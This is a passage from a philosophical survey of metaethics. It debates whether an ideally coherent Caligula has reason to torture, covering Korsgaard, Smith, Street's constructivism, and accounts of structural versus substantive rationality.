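Korsgaard also describes a student and a teacher who settle on a time to meet. She thinks they reason together towards a single decision, instead of each consulting private reasons and announcing the result. This may describe most conversations well, but to show that Caligula is incoherent, she would have to show that nobody could understand another person without reasoning with him in this way. Negotiators, spies and torturers routinely seem to understand people without doing so.

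Even if Korsgaard could show this, it might not follow that Caligula should stop. She does not claim that our obligations as human beings always override those that come from our particular identities, and she offers no account of how to settle conflicts between them. An emperor who took his identity as a torturer seriously enough might have an obligation to torture that conflicts with his obligation as a human being not to.

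### Declining to be an agent

David Enoch raises a difficulty that would remain even if all of Korsgaard's steps were true. Suppose nobody counts as an agent unless he values everyone's humanity. Caligula can say he is happy to be a "shmagent", Enoch's word for someone who is very like an agent but lacks the commitment that agency requires. Similarly, if two people move chess pieces around a board without trying to checkmate each other, we can tell them they are not playing chess, but they may not care.

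The standard reply is that the shmagent defeats himself. When he asks why he should be an agent, he is asking for a reason, and asking for reasons is something agents do. Leffler thinks this reply can survive the objections, but argues that there could be more sophisticated shmagents, who have practical reasons without being agents.

A perfectly coherent Caligula could ask for reasons, weigh them and act on them. If this is enough to make him an agent, then agents need not value other people's humanity. If agency requires something more, he lacks it, but he has not contradicted himself. A critic would have to explain why he ought to be an agent in the more demanding sense, and could not simply answer that agents must value humanity.

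### Smith's two capacities

Constitutivists try to derive people's reasons from what it is to be an agent. In *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, Enoch examines Smith's recent version of constitutivism and says that, if Smith is right, it is better placed to answer the objections that were a problem for earlier versions.

In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith begins with two capacities that any rational agent has to some degree, the capacity to believe things for reasons and the capacity to realise her desires. These can conflict. For example, a man who longs to be healthy may persuade himself that a lump is harmless and avoid the doctor who could tell him otherwise. He gets the comfort he wants by failing to believe what his evidence supports. Smith's argument from this conflict has seven steps if we draw out what it implies for torturers.

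1. A fully rational person has both capacities and exercises them fully, without either interfering with the other.
2. Some desires lead people to interfere with their own reasoning, as in wishful thinking.
3. Only a dominant final desire to keep both capacities and not interfere with their exercise, now or in the future, reliably prevents this. So every fully rational person has such a desire.
4. Agony prevents people from exercising these capacities.
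5. So every fully rational person wants to avoid present and future agony, as a means to keeping her capacities in use.
6. A fully rational person must also want to preserve other people's capacities and not interfere with them. (Weakest step.)
7. So no fully rational person would devote himself to causing agony.

The first five steps are Smith's answer to Parfit's Agony Argument. Parfit thought that subjectivists could not require anyone to have particular final ends, except perhaps a few that people need in order to be agents. Smith replies that Parfit overlooks the difference between what subjectivists assume and what they can derive. They can assume only that a fully rational mind is coherent, and derive from this that it desires to avoid agony. If Smith is right, the Tuesday man is incoherent, because agony will stop him from thinking and acting on a Tuesday just as on a Wednesday.

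This is an odd explanation of why people should avoid agony. A general anaesthetic stops people from thinking and acting more completely than agony does, so Smith's derivation gives a patient at least as much reason to avoid three hours under anaesthetic as three hours of agony. Smith can add that most patients also want to avoid agony because of how it feels, but the Tuesday man has no such desire about next Tuesday. The derivation also gives him no reason to avoid severe pain that would leave his mind clear. Smith suggests that such pain would not be agony, because agony may differ from mere pain in undermining the capacities to think and act. But the Tuesday man would still seem foolish if he chose such pain.

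### From one's own capacities to other people's

Caligula can accept everything in Smith's argument that concerns Caligula's own capacities. He needs a clear head and the power to carry out his plans, so he has reason to protect both. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith extends the argument to other people with the words "or anyone else's for that matter", and says that he cannot rehearse all the supporting arguments there. The original argument for the desire was that without it, one of a person's capacities may undermine the other. But Caligula's own capacities can still work together when he leaves a prisoner unable to think.

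Smith argues for the missing step in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. He starts from the idea that agents, like parasites, belong to a kind with its own standard of success. A good parasite succeeds in living off its host. A good agent does what she has most reason to do, and does it robustly, meaning she would still do it if her circumstances were different.

Smith then compares two theories of the ideal agent. On the Humean theory, her reasons depend on the desires she would have if her desires were general, unified and coherent. Whether she can act on these reasons depends partly on other people. They will not stop her if their desires harmonise with hers, if she can dominate them or if they cannot reach her, but otherwise she is vulnerable.

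On Smith's theory, ideal agents want everyone to have the two capacities, want not to interfere with anyone's exercise of them, and live among other ideal agents. An ideal agent who lost the desire not to interfere would be open to criticism for lacking it, and would use self-control to leave the others alone. Ideal agents are therefore more secure on this theory than on the Humean one. Since the two theories fit a scientific picture of the world equally well, Smith concludes that we should prefer his. He postpones the question of whether it is the best theory of all.

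But Caligula's success depends on other people's restraint, not on his own. He would be safest if nobody interfered with him, and this does not require him to leave them alone. Smith's comparison with parasites illustrates this, since the best parasites flourish at their hosts' expense. Smith might answer that a tyrant who relies on domination is insecure because he could lose his power. That is true, but it shows only that Caligula is taking a risk, and people can coherently take risks for what they value most.

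Smith gives grounds for preferring a theory that counts Caligula as defective because he lacks certain desires, but he does not identify two attitudes of Caligula's that conflict. In the same paper, he accepts that people can want very different things without any apparent failure of coherence or unity. His argument is also vague about how much weight people should give to helping others, not interfering with them, and doing whatever else they want.

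Bukoski raised two objections to earlier versions of Smith's argument, and Lindeman answers both in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*. The first is that a good thing of its kind need not preserve itself. A good missile, for instance, destroys itself when it hits its target. Lindeman replies that hitting the target completes the missile's task, whereas an agent's task is never complete. People who value their health or their friends never finish pursuing what they value, so an ideal agent needs capacities that last. This is a good reply, and it also applies to Caligula, because his pursuit of others' suffering is never complete either.

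Bukoski's other objection is that Smith treats a person's relationship to other people as if it were like her relationship to her future self. Lindeman answers that Smith needs only two similarities between the two relationships. A person can affect both her own future capacities and other people's, although she can directly exercise only those she has now. She also depends on others, as she depends on her past self, for resources and for not interfering with her. If she harms someone she later needs, she indirectly damages her own capacities. Anyone might turn out to be someone she needs, so only a desire not to interfere with anyone guarantees that she will avoid this. Lindeman acknowledges that an agent is overwhelmingly unlikely ever to need most people in this way, but says that an ideal agent must be ready for every possibility.

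Suppose Caligula tortures a prisoner until she loses her mind, and later falls ill with a disease that only she knew how to cure. He will wish he had left her alone. But she might instead have escaped and killed him, and then he would have wished he had disabled her sooner. If he must prepare for every possibility, he must prepare for both, and it is not clear that sparing everyone is the best way to do so. He could also keep skilled prisoners in good health and torment only those who have nothing to offer.

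This defence also makes other people's capacities important to the emperor only as a backup he might need. If he is cautious, he might be better off caring about them for their own sake, because he would then never damage something he might need, but that doesn't show he is incoherent if he doesn't care. Lindeman claims only that Smith's project has better resources than Bukoski allows, and is not convinced that it will succeed.

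### Social norms and the body

Kantians try to derive reasons from the bare capacity for practical reasoning, and Humeans such as Street derive them from what each person happens to value. Walden argues that both overlook ways of reasoning that depend on the norms people have internalised and the bodies they have. Nobody reasons in these ways just by being an agent, but they are more fundamental than particular values and harder to change.

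In his main example, someone insults Igor, who lives in a culture of honour. Igor seems to have a reason to challenge the man to a duel. But if his values gave him reasons only to take the necessary means to his ends, they would not give him this reason, because he might instead save his honour with a brilliant speech against duelling or by humiliating the man in some ingenious way. Igor has probably never thought of most of these alternatives, so we can't easily explain his reason to duel by supposing that he ranks them all.

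Walden proposes that Igor's upbringing has already limited his options. Internalised norms guide him as English grammar does when he speaks. Grammar doesn't determine what he talks about, but it shapes how he can talk about it, and he cannot change it just by deciding to. Walden argues that we should work out Igor's reasons within these limits, where a duel really is necessary. The body limits options in a similar way. Someone who wants a sip of tea reaches for the cup without considering whether to teleport the tea into his mouth.

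Walden uses this idea to explain how morality can give people reasons that their own values would not. The first three steps below are his argument, and the last two are additions needed to extend it to Caligula.

1. A person's reasons depend on the options that her internalised norms and her body leave open, as well as on what she values.
2. People who grow up in a moral community often internalise norms that stop them from even considering certain wrongs, such as petty theft.
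3. So they often have no reason to commit those wrongs, even if doing so would get them something they want.
4. Caligula has internalised norms of this kind against torture. (Weakest step.)
5. So he has no reason to torture anyone.

If Caligula grew up in a court where torture was ordinary entertainment, he never internalised such norms, so Walden's argument does not apply to him. His upbringing might even have given him further reasons for cruelty, just as Igor's upbringing gives Igor a reason to fight. Caligula's body affects how he can reach the dungeon, but it does not stop him from considering what to do there.

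Walden does not claim that his proposal covers such people. He accepts that it does not show that everyone has moral reasons whatever they value, and that the norms in question belong to particular societies. A strong enough desire may cancel the norms' effect even in people who have internalised them, and professional burglars can train themselves out of them. The proposal works better for ordinary people, because it explains why someone who could easily steal a wallet may have no reason to, even if he wants the money and does not much care about the owner.

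Another Caligula might have grown up with norms against torture and still feel their pull. He would not yet be ideally coherent, because his norms would forbid what he most wants to do. But he could become coherent by getting rid of either the norms or the cruelty. Walden says that someone who comes to reject the racism she grew up with may have to retrain herself to reason without it, and Caligula could get rid of his scruples the same way.

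## The view that a coherent Caligula has reason to be cruel

Kantians try to show that Caligula would stop being cruel if he became fully coherent. Sharon Street thinks they fail and accepts that a fully coherent Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people, meaning a reason that settles what he should do. She bases this conclusion on Humean constructivism, a general theory of reasons that she set out in several papers from 2008 onwards.

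### How reasons follow from values

In *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Greif (2025) introduces the theory by asking whether we value things because they are valuable or they are valuable because we value them. Street answers that things are valuable ultimately because we value them. She imagines two simple organisms, one of which values only its own survival and the other only its own death. Neither is mistaken, since neither has any other value by which to judge the one it has, and Street recognises no outside standard. If each comes across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason not to eat it, even if it knows nothing about the poison, and the second has a reason to eat it.

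For a person, the theory works in four steps.

1. Start with her practical standpoint, which consists of everything she takes to be good or bad, required or optional, or a reason for something else.
2. Add the rules that anyone must follow to count as valuing anything. For example, nobody values an end if she knowingly sees no reason to take the necessary means to it.
3. Add the facts about her situation, including those she does not know.
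4. A judgement about her reasons is true if it follows from all of this, or, as Street puts it, if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons.

Street wants the second step to describe valuing without recommending any values. She compares someone who breaks its rules to a "parent" who has no children, and who is therefore not a parent at all rather than a bad one.

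Caligula takes himself to have conclusive reason to make other people suffer as much as possible. Suppose he can do this only by torturing his prisoners. On this view, he then has a reason to torture them, and it is conclusive because none of his other values counts against it. His victims' suffering gives him a reason to stop only if something he values makes it one, and nothing does. Kantians such as Korsgaard believe that some moral judgements follow from every possible standpoint, but Street thinks that none do.

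Schwartz and Velasco report that Street, in a footnote about a stamp collector called Ben, explains that a conditional claim follows from the nature of valuing. Given a love of stamps, and whatever else is relevant, a person has reason to add to his collection. Similarly, given Caligula's values, he has reason to torture. If Street is right, this is more than Caligula's opinion of himself, and his victims would be mistaken to deny it.

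### When values conflict

Street's example of the chili with nuts shows why the theory also needs a way of ranking values. Suppose that anyone who judges that she has conclusive reason to pursue an end also has conclusive reason to take the necessary means. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout, points out that the woman in the example, who is allergic to nuts, would then have conclusive reason both to eat the chili and not to eat it, which is a contradiction.

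Street avoids this by letting the deeper judgement prevail. A judgement is deeper the more strongly the person holds it and the closer it lies to the centre of her web of judgements.

This ranking could also protect cruelty. A slightly less coherent Caligula might feel that he ought to free a prisoner because she reminds him of his sister. If his whole life is organised around making people suffer, that aim is deeper than his moment of pity, so he has conclusive reason to keep her locked up.

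The handout's objection is that the ranking does not follow from what it is to value something. Street replies that the question is about this agent's reasons, and that an agent should be identified, in an important sense, with her strongest and most central values. The handout's response is that Street's reply assumes that a person's identity determines her reasons, which is itself a claim about what matters.

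The handout describes a similar gap in simpler means-end cases. Suppose that Anna judges that Ben has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and that he can get there only by plane. By Anna's lights, Ben has a reason to take a plane, but he may not really have one, since Anna may be wrong about Ben. So even when something is a reason by Caligula's own lights, we can conclude that he has that reason only if we add the premise that each person's own values ultimately determine her reasons. Street may be able to defend this premise, but she cannot derive it just by analysing the concept of valuing, and her opponents deny it.

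### How Street softens the verdict

Street asks her readers to look closely at coherent eccentrics before rejecting what she says about them. One of her examples is Gibbard's coherent anorexic, who would rather starve than have a fuller figure. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* quotes her suggestion that, after long talks had convinced us that the woman was consistent and understood the facts, we might tell her to do "whatever floats your boat". Few people would say this to Caligula, so Street needs to say more about him.

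Street argues that a coherent Caligula would be very unlike us. Real tyrants usually love someone, want admiration or feel the need to justify themselves, and any of these could give them reasons to stop. Barros, who defends a version of Street's theory in his dissertation, adds that we should expect human beings' justified values to overlap a great deal, because they share a natural history and live in societies. The theory therefore does little to justify actual torturers, since it implies that Caligula has reason to torture only if he lacks almost everything that makes other people's suffering matter to human beings.

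This makes the verdict less alarming in practice, but doesn't show that it is true. The detail Street added about Indy, who is calm about pain on Tuesdays, removed the suffering that had made his choice seem foolish, but adding detail to Caligula's story does not remove his victims' suffering. An objectivist can agree that Caligula is as alien as a visitor from another planet and still think that the visitor has a reason not to torture anyone.

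Street also points out that the rest of us keep our own reasons to stop him. Barros supports this by arguing that if a senator tries to stop Caligula, the attempt is the senator's own action, so the senator's values determine whether there is reason to make it. A striker can have every reason to shoot while the goalkeeper has every reason to save the shot, and neither needs to think the other is confused.

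Blame is more difficult. Bernard Williams suggested that blaming someone can appeal to his wish to be respected by the people who blame him, even if he had no other reason to act differently, but Caligula has no such wish. Barros turns instead to what the philosopher Elinor Mason calls detached blame, which is not meant to get through to the wrongdoer but can show other people which values we stand by. Barros also draws on P. F. Strawson's distinction between treating someone as a person to reason with and treating him as something to manage or fight. We could fight Caligula and even negotiate with him, but we could not reason him out of his cruelty.

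A remaining problem with Street's theory is its implication that a prisoner begging Caligula for mercy can offer him a bribe but cannot truthfully tell him that her agony is a reason to stop. Her friends' reasons to rescue her do not solve this problem, because they are not reasons for him.

Finally, Street argues that we should separate intuitions about moral reasons from claims about what someone has most reason to do, all things considered. When people say that Caligula ought to stop, they may mean that morality forbids what he is doing. As Foot argued, this could be true even if he has no reason to obey morality. Street can then call him vicious and his acts wrong. Greif infers from the theory that Caligula's conduct would be right, but this follows only if an act is right whenever the agent has most reason to do it. Greif takes constructivists to assume this because he interprets them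 as explaining all talk of right and wrong in terms of the agent's reasons. To keep her distinction, Street would have to explain moral wrongness in some other way, perhaps by the standards of people who care about morality.

The distinction probably explains part of the reaction to Caligula. But many people who keep it in mind will still think that the prisoner's screams give Caligula a reason to stop, whatever he wants, and Street has to say that this belief is false.

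### Disagreeing with someone who has made no mistake

If Caligula has reasoned perfectly, it is unclear what he and a senator who calls torture wrong disagree about. Barros looks for an answer in the philosophy of language.

According to indexical contextualism, "wrong" works much like "today". If someone says on 5 October 2015 that today is sunny, and someone else says a year later that today is not sunny, they do not contradict each other, because they are talking about different days. In the same way, the senator would mean that torture is wrong by the senator's standards, and Caligula would mean that it is not wrong by Caligula's. Each could then agree with what the other says. On this theory, condemning torture also seems to be merely describing someone's standards.

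Barros prefers non-indexical contextualism. On this view, the senator affirms exactly what Caligula denies, but whether each is right depends on the speaker's own standards. Some philosophers treat time similarly. They think "John is a firefighter" can express the same thought in 1995 and in 2005 but be true only in 1995, because John has since retired. The senator and Caligula can therefore contradict each other without either being mistaken, which the philosopher Max Kölbel calls faultless disagreement.

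Paul Boghossian argues that this is incoherent. If the senator judges that torture is wrong, the senator must also accept that this judgment is true and that its denial is false. But then anyone who believes that torture is not wrong, as Caligula does, is mistaken, so the disagreement is not faultless.

Barros offers two replies. The first, from Berit Brogaard, is that we normally use the speaker's circumstances, rather than our own, to assess whether a statement was true. The senator therefore cannot move straight from "torture is wrong" to a verdict on Caligula's statement. The second is that the senator must call Caligula's judgement false but can also call it accurate, where a judgement is accurate if it is true by the standards of the person making it. John MacFarlane's rival theory rules this out because, under it, the evaluator's standards apply to both judgements. Barros replies that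 two people already disagree if neither could accept the other's judgement without changing her mind.

Barros also cites experiments in which participants often denied that one of two people who disagreed about morality had to be wrong. In a study by Khoo and Knobe (2016), participants were more likely to deny this the more the two people's cultures differed. A large minority still thought someone had to be wrong. Barros acknowledges that nobody has tested people's reactions to a perfectly coherent Caligula.

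This account may explain how people can disagree about whether torture is wrong, but it helps less with the claim that causes trouble for Street, about what Caligula has reason to do. Greif points out that Street makes the truth of such claims depend on the standpoint of the person whose reasons they are, whoever is speaking. On her view, then, the senator's claim that Caligula has conclusive reason to stop is false. Barros could let the speaker's standards settle this claim too. The senator could then truly say that Caligula has reason to stop, but Barros would have given up the verdict he set out to defend.

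### Whether the conviction is evidence

Street's opponents can argue that her theory must be false because they are surer that Caligula has a reason to stop than they are of any theory that denies it. Someone who is 95 per cent confident that he has such a reason cannot coherently be more than 5 per cent confident in a theory that entails he has none. Street cannot dismiss the example as imaginary, because she accepts that hypothetical cases test theories of value. She needs to give people grounds for being less confident that Caligula has a reason to stop.

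*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) contains an argument that could be used for this purpose. It argues against realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, such as our desires and our judgements about reasons. Parfit's objectivism is a form of realism.

The argument begins with the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Creatures who saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants. Most people believe they should protect their children and repay kindness, as evolutionary theory would lead us to expect. Street thinks evolution influenced these reflective judgements indirectly, by shaping more basic tendencies, some of which we share with chimpanzees. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt called upon to kill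 other males' offspring, and our considered views would probably have been different too.

Realists must then explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths they believe in. If there is no relation, our values could match those truths only by luck, like a boat reaching Bermuda by drifting on the wind and tides. Reflection cannot solve this problem, according to Street, because people can assess some of their values only by relying on other values, which evolution has also influenced.

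Alternatively, realists can say that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise truths about value. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that there is a better one. Judging that one should return favours may have been useful simply because it led people to return them, much as a reflex is useful because it pulls a hand away from a hot surface. This explanation is simpler and clearer than the realist's, better explains why people make the particular judgements they do, and does not depend on those judgements being true.

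Constructivists avoid the problem because they think truths about our reasons depend on the values we have, many of which evolution gave us. On their view, evolution didn't have to lead us to truths independent of those values.

Street quotes Parfit's suggestion that natural selection favoured our ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured the speed of cheetahs. Parfit developed this into a reply in *On What Matters*. Early humans who responded well to evidence formed true beliefs about the world, which helped them to survive. Their descendants could then use the same general ability to recognise other truths, including truths about mathematics and about what people have reason to do. On this view, natural selection did not have to favour true beliefs about cruelty in particular, because people could reach them through this general ability.

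The comparison with mathematics helps Parfit because nobody supposes that our ancestors had more children if they understood prime numbers. But Street can reply that thinking well about value still requires starting points. Someone who miscounted the lions near her camp might have been killed, so there was some evolutionary pressure to get simple arithmetic right. It is harder to see what pressure there was to judge the importance of a stranger's pain correctly. Realists can answer that pain obviously matters to anyone who thinks about it, but that answer relies on the kind of judgement Street is questioning.

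Guardo's more recent *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* is broadly sympathetic to the argument but raises a doubt about the Bermuda option. Street assumes that we can dismiss the conclusion that most of our judgements about reasons are probably wrong. Guardo replies that the idea of objective truths about reasons that we cannot know is at least coherent, and that the idea's unattractiveness may not be evidence against it.

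Guardo mainly objects that Street's argument relies on standards for forming beliefs, such as a preference for simpler and clearer scientific explanations. Street holds that reasons for belief also depend on each person's standpoint. Guardo imagines Shannon, who does not accept that she should believe a claim her other views make very likely if believing it would make her severely depressed. Believing the sceptical conclusion would have this effect, so she can reject it by her own standards. Street has claimed that constructivism follows from every possible standpoint, but it does not follow from Shannon's. Guardo does not think this matters much in practice, because actual realists accept ordinary scientific standards and so have reason to take the argument seriously.

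Even if the argument succeeds against realists, it doesn't show that Caligula has reason to torture. Someone persuaded by it could conclude that nobody, Caligula included, has any reasons at all. Nor is it clear how fully evolution explains the conviction that he has a reason to stop. Evolution readily explains why people fear torturers and want to punish them, but it is less obvious why natural selection would favour the further belief that a torturer has a reason to stop even if he could never come to care about it. That belief might come from culture, philosophical reflection or the ordinary use of moral language. Street says that a similar dilemma could be constructed for other causes, but she would then need a good explanation of how those causes produced the belief.

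Street also argues that realists cannot treat pain as bad independently of our attitudes. Suppose we define pain as a sensation that someone could enjoy. If a drug made a patient with a broken leg enjoy the feeling, it would be implausible to insist that the feeling itself still gave him a reason to end it. If we instead define pain as a sensation that the person experiencing it takes to be bad, its badness depends partly on an evaluative attitude.

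Parfit could accept most of this, since he thinks suffering is bad partly because the sufferer dislikes the feeling. When Caligula tortures a prisoner, the dislike that matters is the prisoner's. An objectivist can grant that her agony would not be bad if she did not mind it, and still hold that it gives Caligula a reason to stop, even though he enjoys it. Street's argument about pain supports the claim that its badness depends on somebody's attitudes, but does not show that they must be the attitudes of the person deciding what to do.

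### Too many reasons and too few

Caligula is the main example critics use when they object that constructivism implies people have too many reasons. Critics also object that it implies people have too few, as with those who see no reason to save a drowning child.

Street has a good answer for most people in this position. A bystander who says she has no reason to help may be wrong by her own standards, because she loves children, would want a stranger to save her own child or hopes to be a decent person. On Street's theory, she has whatever reasons follow from these values, whether or not she notices them. But if nothing the bystander values counts in favour of saving the child, Street must say that she has no reason to do so. Street's defence is then the same as for Caligula, and it probably won't convince anyone who was unconvinced by it there.

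*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* adds that the theory can leave muddled people with no reasons at all. One example is a customer whose judgements about soup and salad contradict each other, so that neither is genuine. Both dishes are tasty and filling, but she does not see this as a reason to choose either, so nothing in her standpoint seems to give her one. The theory would then give her no reasons, even though it would give a coherent torturer conclusive ones.

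Constructivists might appeal to the customer's other judgement, that she ought to have something for lunch. Soup would do, so perhaps she has a reason to have it. The paper replies that a reason to pursue an end may not give us a reason to take every means that would achieve it. Suicide would end hunger, but hungry people do not seem to have even a weak reason to kill themselves. Constructivists could add an exception for any means that the person judges she has no reason to take. But to be consistent, they would have to extend it to necessary means. A traveller who did not realise that she could reach Rome only by plane, and saw no reason to board one, would then lose her reason to go to Rome. Street's theory was supposed to prevent ignorance from having that effect.

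A more modest answer works better. If soup and salad are the only things on the menu, the customer must have one of them to have lunch. Street's means-end rule therefore gives her a reason to have one or the other, as the paper notes in passing. She has no separate reason for either dish, but she has a reason not to leave without eating. Many people will still think that the soup's being tasty and filling is a reason to have it. The example stipulates that the customer does not regard it as one, so this objection again assumes that some things give people reasons regardless of what they value.

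### Greif's objections

Several of Greif's objections concern eccentrics in particular, including one about agents with a single value. Under Street's definition, an agent tests each judgement against their *other* judgements, so an agent with only one value has nothing to test it against. Gibbard's Caligula is close to being such an agent, because all he wants is for other people to suffer. The value he places on their suffering would then be neither correct nor incorrect, and it is unclear why it should give him any reasons. Greif argues that constructivists cannot simply forbid him to justify the value by appealing to the value itself, since someone who values his life because he values it may be reasoning badly but still values something.

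Constructivists can answer by dropping the word "other", which the handout already recommends because of how Street handles conflicts. A value would then pass the test if it fits with everything in the agent's standpoint, including itself. Caligula's cruelty would pass easily, but so would the value of any agent who has only one, so passing would mean little.

Greif also doubts that the concept of valuing determines how values should be ranked. Someone who puts the pleasure of smoking ahead of a stronger wish for long-term health may be irrational, but he still values things. Greif then describes a woman who is hiding that she is a lesbian. Her sexuality is one strong value that conflicts with many somewhat weaker ones, including her religious beliefs. The concept of valuing does not settle whether the strong value should prevail. The same question would arise for a ruler with a single consuming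 desire to cause suffering and a dozen mild affections. Street's best reply is probably to admit that in some such cases there is no fact about what a person has most reason to do. She can admit this without changing her view of a perfectly coherent Caligula, because he has no conflicting values to rank.

People can also change their values, and Greif argues that the theory then has trouble identifying mistakes. Suppose that Alex's plans for his seventies give him decisive reason to stop smoking, but he says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking. He may be underestimating how much his health matters to him, or he may have stopped caring about it. If we can't tell which, we can't say that he has made a mistake. Constructivists can reply that one outburst is poor evidence that his values have changed. If Alex still saves for his retirement and is upset by every bad test result, he probably still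 cares about his health. There may be cases that no evidence would settle, but people can still make mistakes that others can't detect.

A complete change of values is more troubling. In another of Greif's examples, Alex was once a member of the Ku Klux Klan and now deeply regrets it. Suppose he was well informed when he joined, and none of his values at the time counted strongly enough against racism. On Street's theory, he had no conclusive reason not to join. Greif concludes that Alex cannot be right to regret joining, since regretting it involves thinking that he should not have done it. A Caligula who became kind and regretted his cruelty would be in the same position.

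The constructivist can say that regret expresses the values a person has now. The reformed Caligula has reason to be horrified by what he did and to make amends to the survivors, even if his former self had no reason to stop. Greif anticipates this reply and says its defenders must explain why regret seems to be about the past. But regret can be about a past act without being about the reasons the person had at the time. On Barros's account of language, the reformed Caligula could also say truly that the torture was wrong, because he would be judging it by his present standards. He still could not say truly that he had a reason to stop at the time, which many people in his position would want to say.

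Greif's last objection is that mistakes can create new reasons. Suppose a kind man reasons badly, wrongly concludes that his sympathy for others is indefensible and gives it up. If he makes enough such mistakes, he could end up with the values of a coherent Caligula, and on Street's theory he would then have conclusive reason to torture people. Greif thinks it is hard to take reasons seriously if they can come from errors like these. Street can reply that nobody's values began as the conclusions of good reasoning. She thinks our love for our children came from natural selection, a process not directed at truth, and we take that love seriously anyway. The kind man's case differs in that he once had values by which he could have recognised his mistake, but after he loses them, he has no reason on Street's theory to want them back.

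## Whether rationality is coherence or response to reasons

Street thinks a perfectly coherent Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people, and most people are sure he has reason to stop. Both sides may be right about whether he is rational, but only if coherence (structural rationality) and response to reasons (substantive rationality) are two different kinds of rationality, so that he could be coherent without responding to reasons. Several philosophers think there is only one kind.

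### Counting mistakes

Fogal and Worsnip defend the two-kinds view with an example in which someone seems to make two distinct mistakes. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. The first belief plainly goes against his evidence, so he is already irrational. He also believes that he can't fly, because he has tried several times and failed. Learning this seems to reveal a second fault. But his evidence supports this new belief, so the second fault can't be another failure to respond to evidence and must instead be that his beliefs are inconsistent.

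Tom's brother Tim also believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but unlike Tom, he believes that he himself can fly. Tim is less rational than Tom in one way, because he has one more belief that goes against his evidence, and more rational in another, because his beliefs are consistent. Fogal and Worsnip argue that we can say both only if we use two standards of rationality.

Fogal and Worsnip make the same argument about intentions. Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, although it gives her no great pleasure, serves no worthwhile purpose and takes up time she could spend better. She knows she has to keep track of the number so far, but she can't be bothered. Since the count is worthless, she has no good reason to keep track, so her failure is a fault of coherence. They add that even an ideally coherent Talia would be seriously irrational, simply because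 she is committed to such a worthless end. By the same reasoning, an ideally coherent Caligula would be seriously irrational too.

Talia's case is less persuasive than Tom's. Almost everyone agrees that Tom's evidence counts against his being Superman, whatever he would like to be true. But Hubin and Street would say that Talia has a reason to count grass if she values counting for its own sake, and that her only mistake is failing to keep track.

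### Reasons that a person can respond to

People aren't irrational for ignoring facts they couldn't have known, so Fogal and Worsnip have to say which reasons rationality requires people to respond to. They use two versions of Williams's petrol example. In one, a barman has served you petrol that looks and smells like gin and tonic. In the other, the petrol looks and smells like petrol and is sitting in a mechanic's garage, but you still believe it is gin and tonic.

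Your reasons support leaving both glasses alone if they depend on the facts, and drinking from both if they depend on your beliefs. If they depend on your evidence, they support drinking the disguised petrol and leaving the obvious petrol alone, which matches the ordinary view of which drinker is irrational. Fogal and Worsnip therefore explain substantive rationality in terms of reasons relative to a person's evidence.

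Caligula knows exactly what his victims feel, so he cannot offer the excuse of the customer in the bar, but he might have a different one. Fogal and Worsnip allow that someone who knows all the facts may not be irrational if he has been rationally misled about what they support. If Caligula's tutors had given him excellent arguments that suffering is good, he might be substantively rational even if suffering gives everyone a reason not to cause it.

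### Attempts to manage with one kind

Broome uses "rational" only for coherence. He doubts that ordinary speakers ever use the word to mean responsive to reasons, and calls that use an invention of philosophers. Fogal and Worsnip reply that people call flat-earthers irrational without checking whether their beliefs conflict with each other. They also notice that Broome slips into the use he rejects in the same passage, when he cites the good evidence for a false belief as the reason it isn't irrational.

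Ralph Wedgwood instead widens the notion of coherence to include responding to evidence. Someone who smells petrol in a glass but believes it contains gin does seem to have clashing states of mind. Fogal and Worsnip reply with an example in which two people forecast the American presidential election in August 2020. Both are 95 per cent confident that Joe Biden will win, which is more confidence than the evidence supports. The first overestimates how strongly the evidence favours Biden. The second recognises that it doesn't support this much confidence, but is 95 per cent confident anyway. Both go wrong, but only the second has a level of confidence that conflicts with her own assessment of the evidence.

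Even if objectivists are right about suffering, Caligula is like the forecaster who overestimates the strength of her evidence. He misjudges what his victims' pain gives him reason to do, and then acts on that judgement. Calling this incoherent would make it easy to show that he is irrational, but it would erase the distinction between being wrong and being in conflict with oneself.

One could also try to reduce coherence to responding to reasons by saying that a coherent person responds to the reasons her own beliefs provide. Fogal and Worsnip object that people can be incoherent without having any relevant beliefs, as when they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also discuss Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought not to help Jim escape from slavery but intends to help him. The reasons Huck's belief provides all favour giving up the intention, yet he could become coherent just as well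 by giving up the belief.

### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

Niko Kolodny doubts that coherence matters in its own right. One of his arguments, in *Why Be Rational?* (2005), starts by supposing that it does.

1. Rationality requires people to do whatever they take themselves to have conclusive reason to do.
2. Suppose that people always have conclusive reason to be rational.
3. Then whenever someone takes himself to have conclusive reason to do something, he really does have it.
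4. But people can be mistaken about their reasons.
5. So people do not always have conclusive reason to be rational.

Caligula believes he has conclusive reason to torture. Suppose rationality requires people to do what they believe they have conclusive reason to do, and that they have conclusive reason to do what rationality requires. Caligula's belief would then make itself true. Broome can resist this argument by giving the requirement wide scope, because Caligula could then comply by giving up his belief. Kolodny denies that every requirement of rationality has wide scope, and he also asks what reason there could be to be coherent.

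Kolodny still has to explain why we feel we should correct incoherence. Suppose a woman believes that she has conclusive reason to phone a friend. She feels that she must phone, but on Kolodny's account this pressure comes from the reason she thinks she has, not from a further reason to be coherent. Way observes in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality* that rationality then seems not to be normative in the sense in which morality and prudence are normative and the rules of freemasonry are not. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), Kolodny calls it a myth that there are requirements of formal coherence as such.

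Daoust reports a related disagreement about deliberation. Kolodny thinks that people who deliberate well attend only to their reasons and evidence. Worsnip replied in 2021 that coherence also matters, because people should treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits. Someone planning a Saturday needn't consider intending to be in both Rome and the Alps. This role for coherence is plausible, but it doesn't support Caligula. Coherence rules out intending to torture without intending the necessary means, but he can satisfy it either by intending both or by giving up torture.

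### Rationality as response to available reasons

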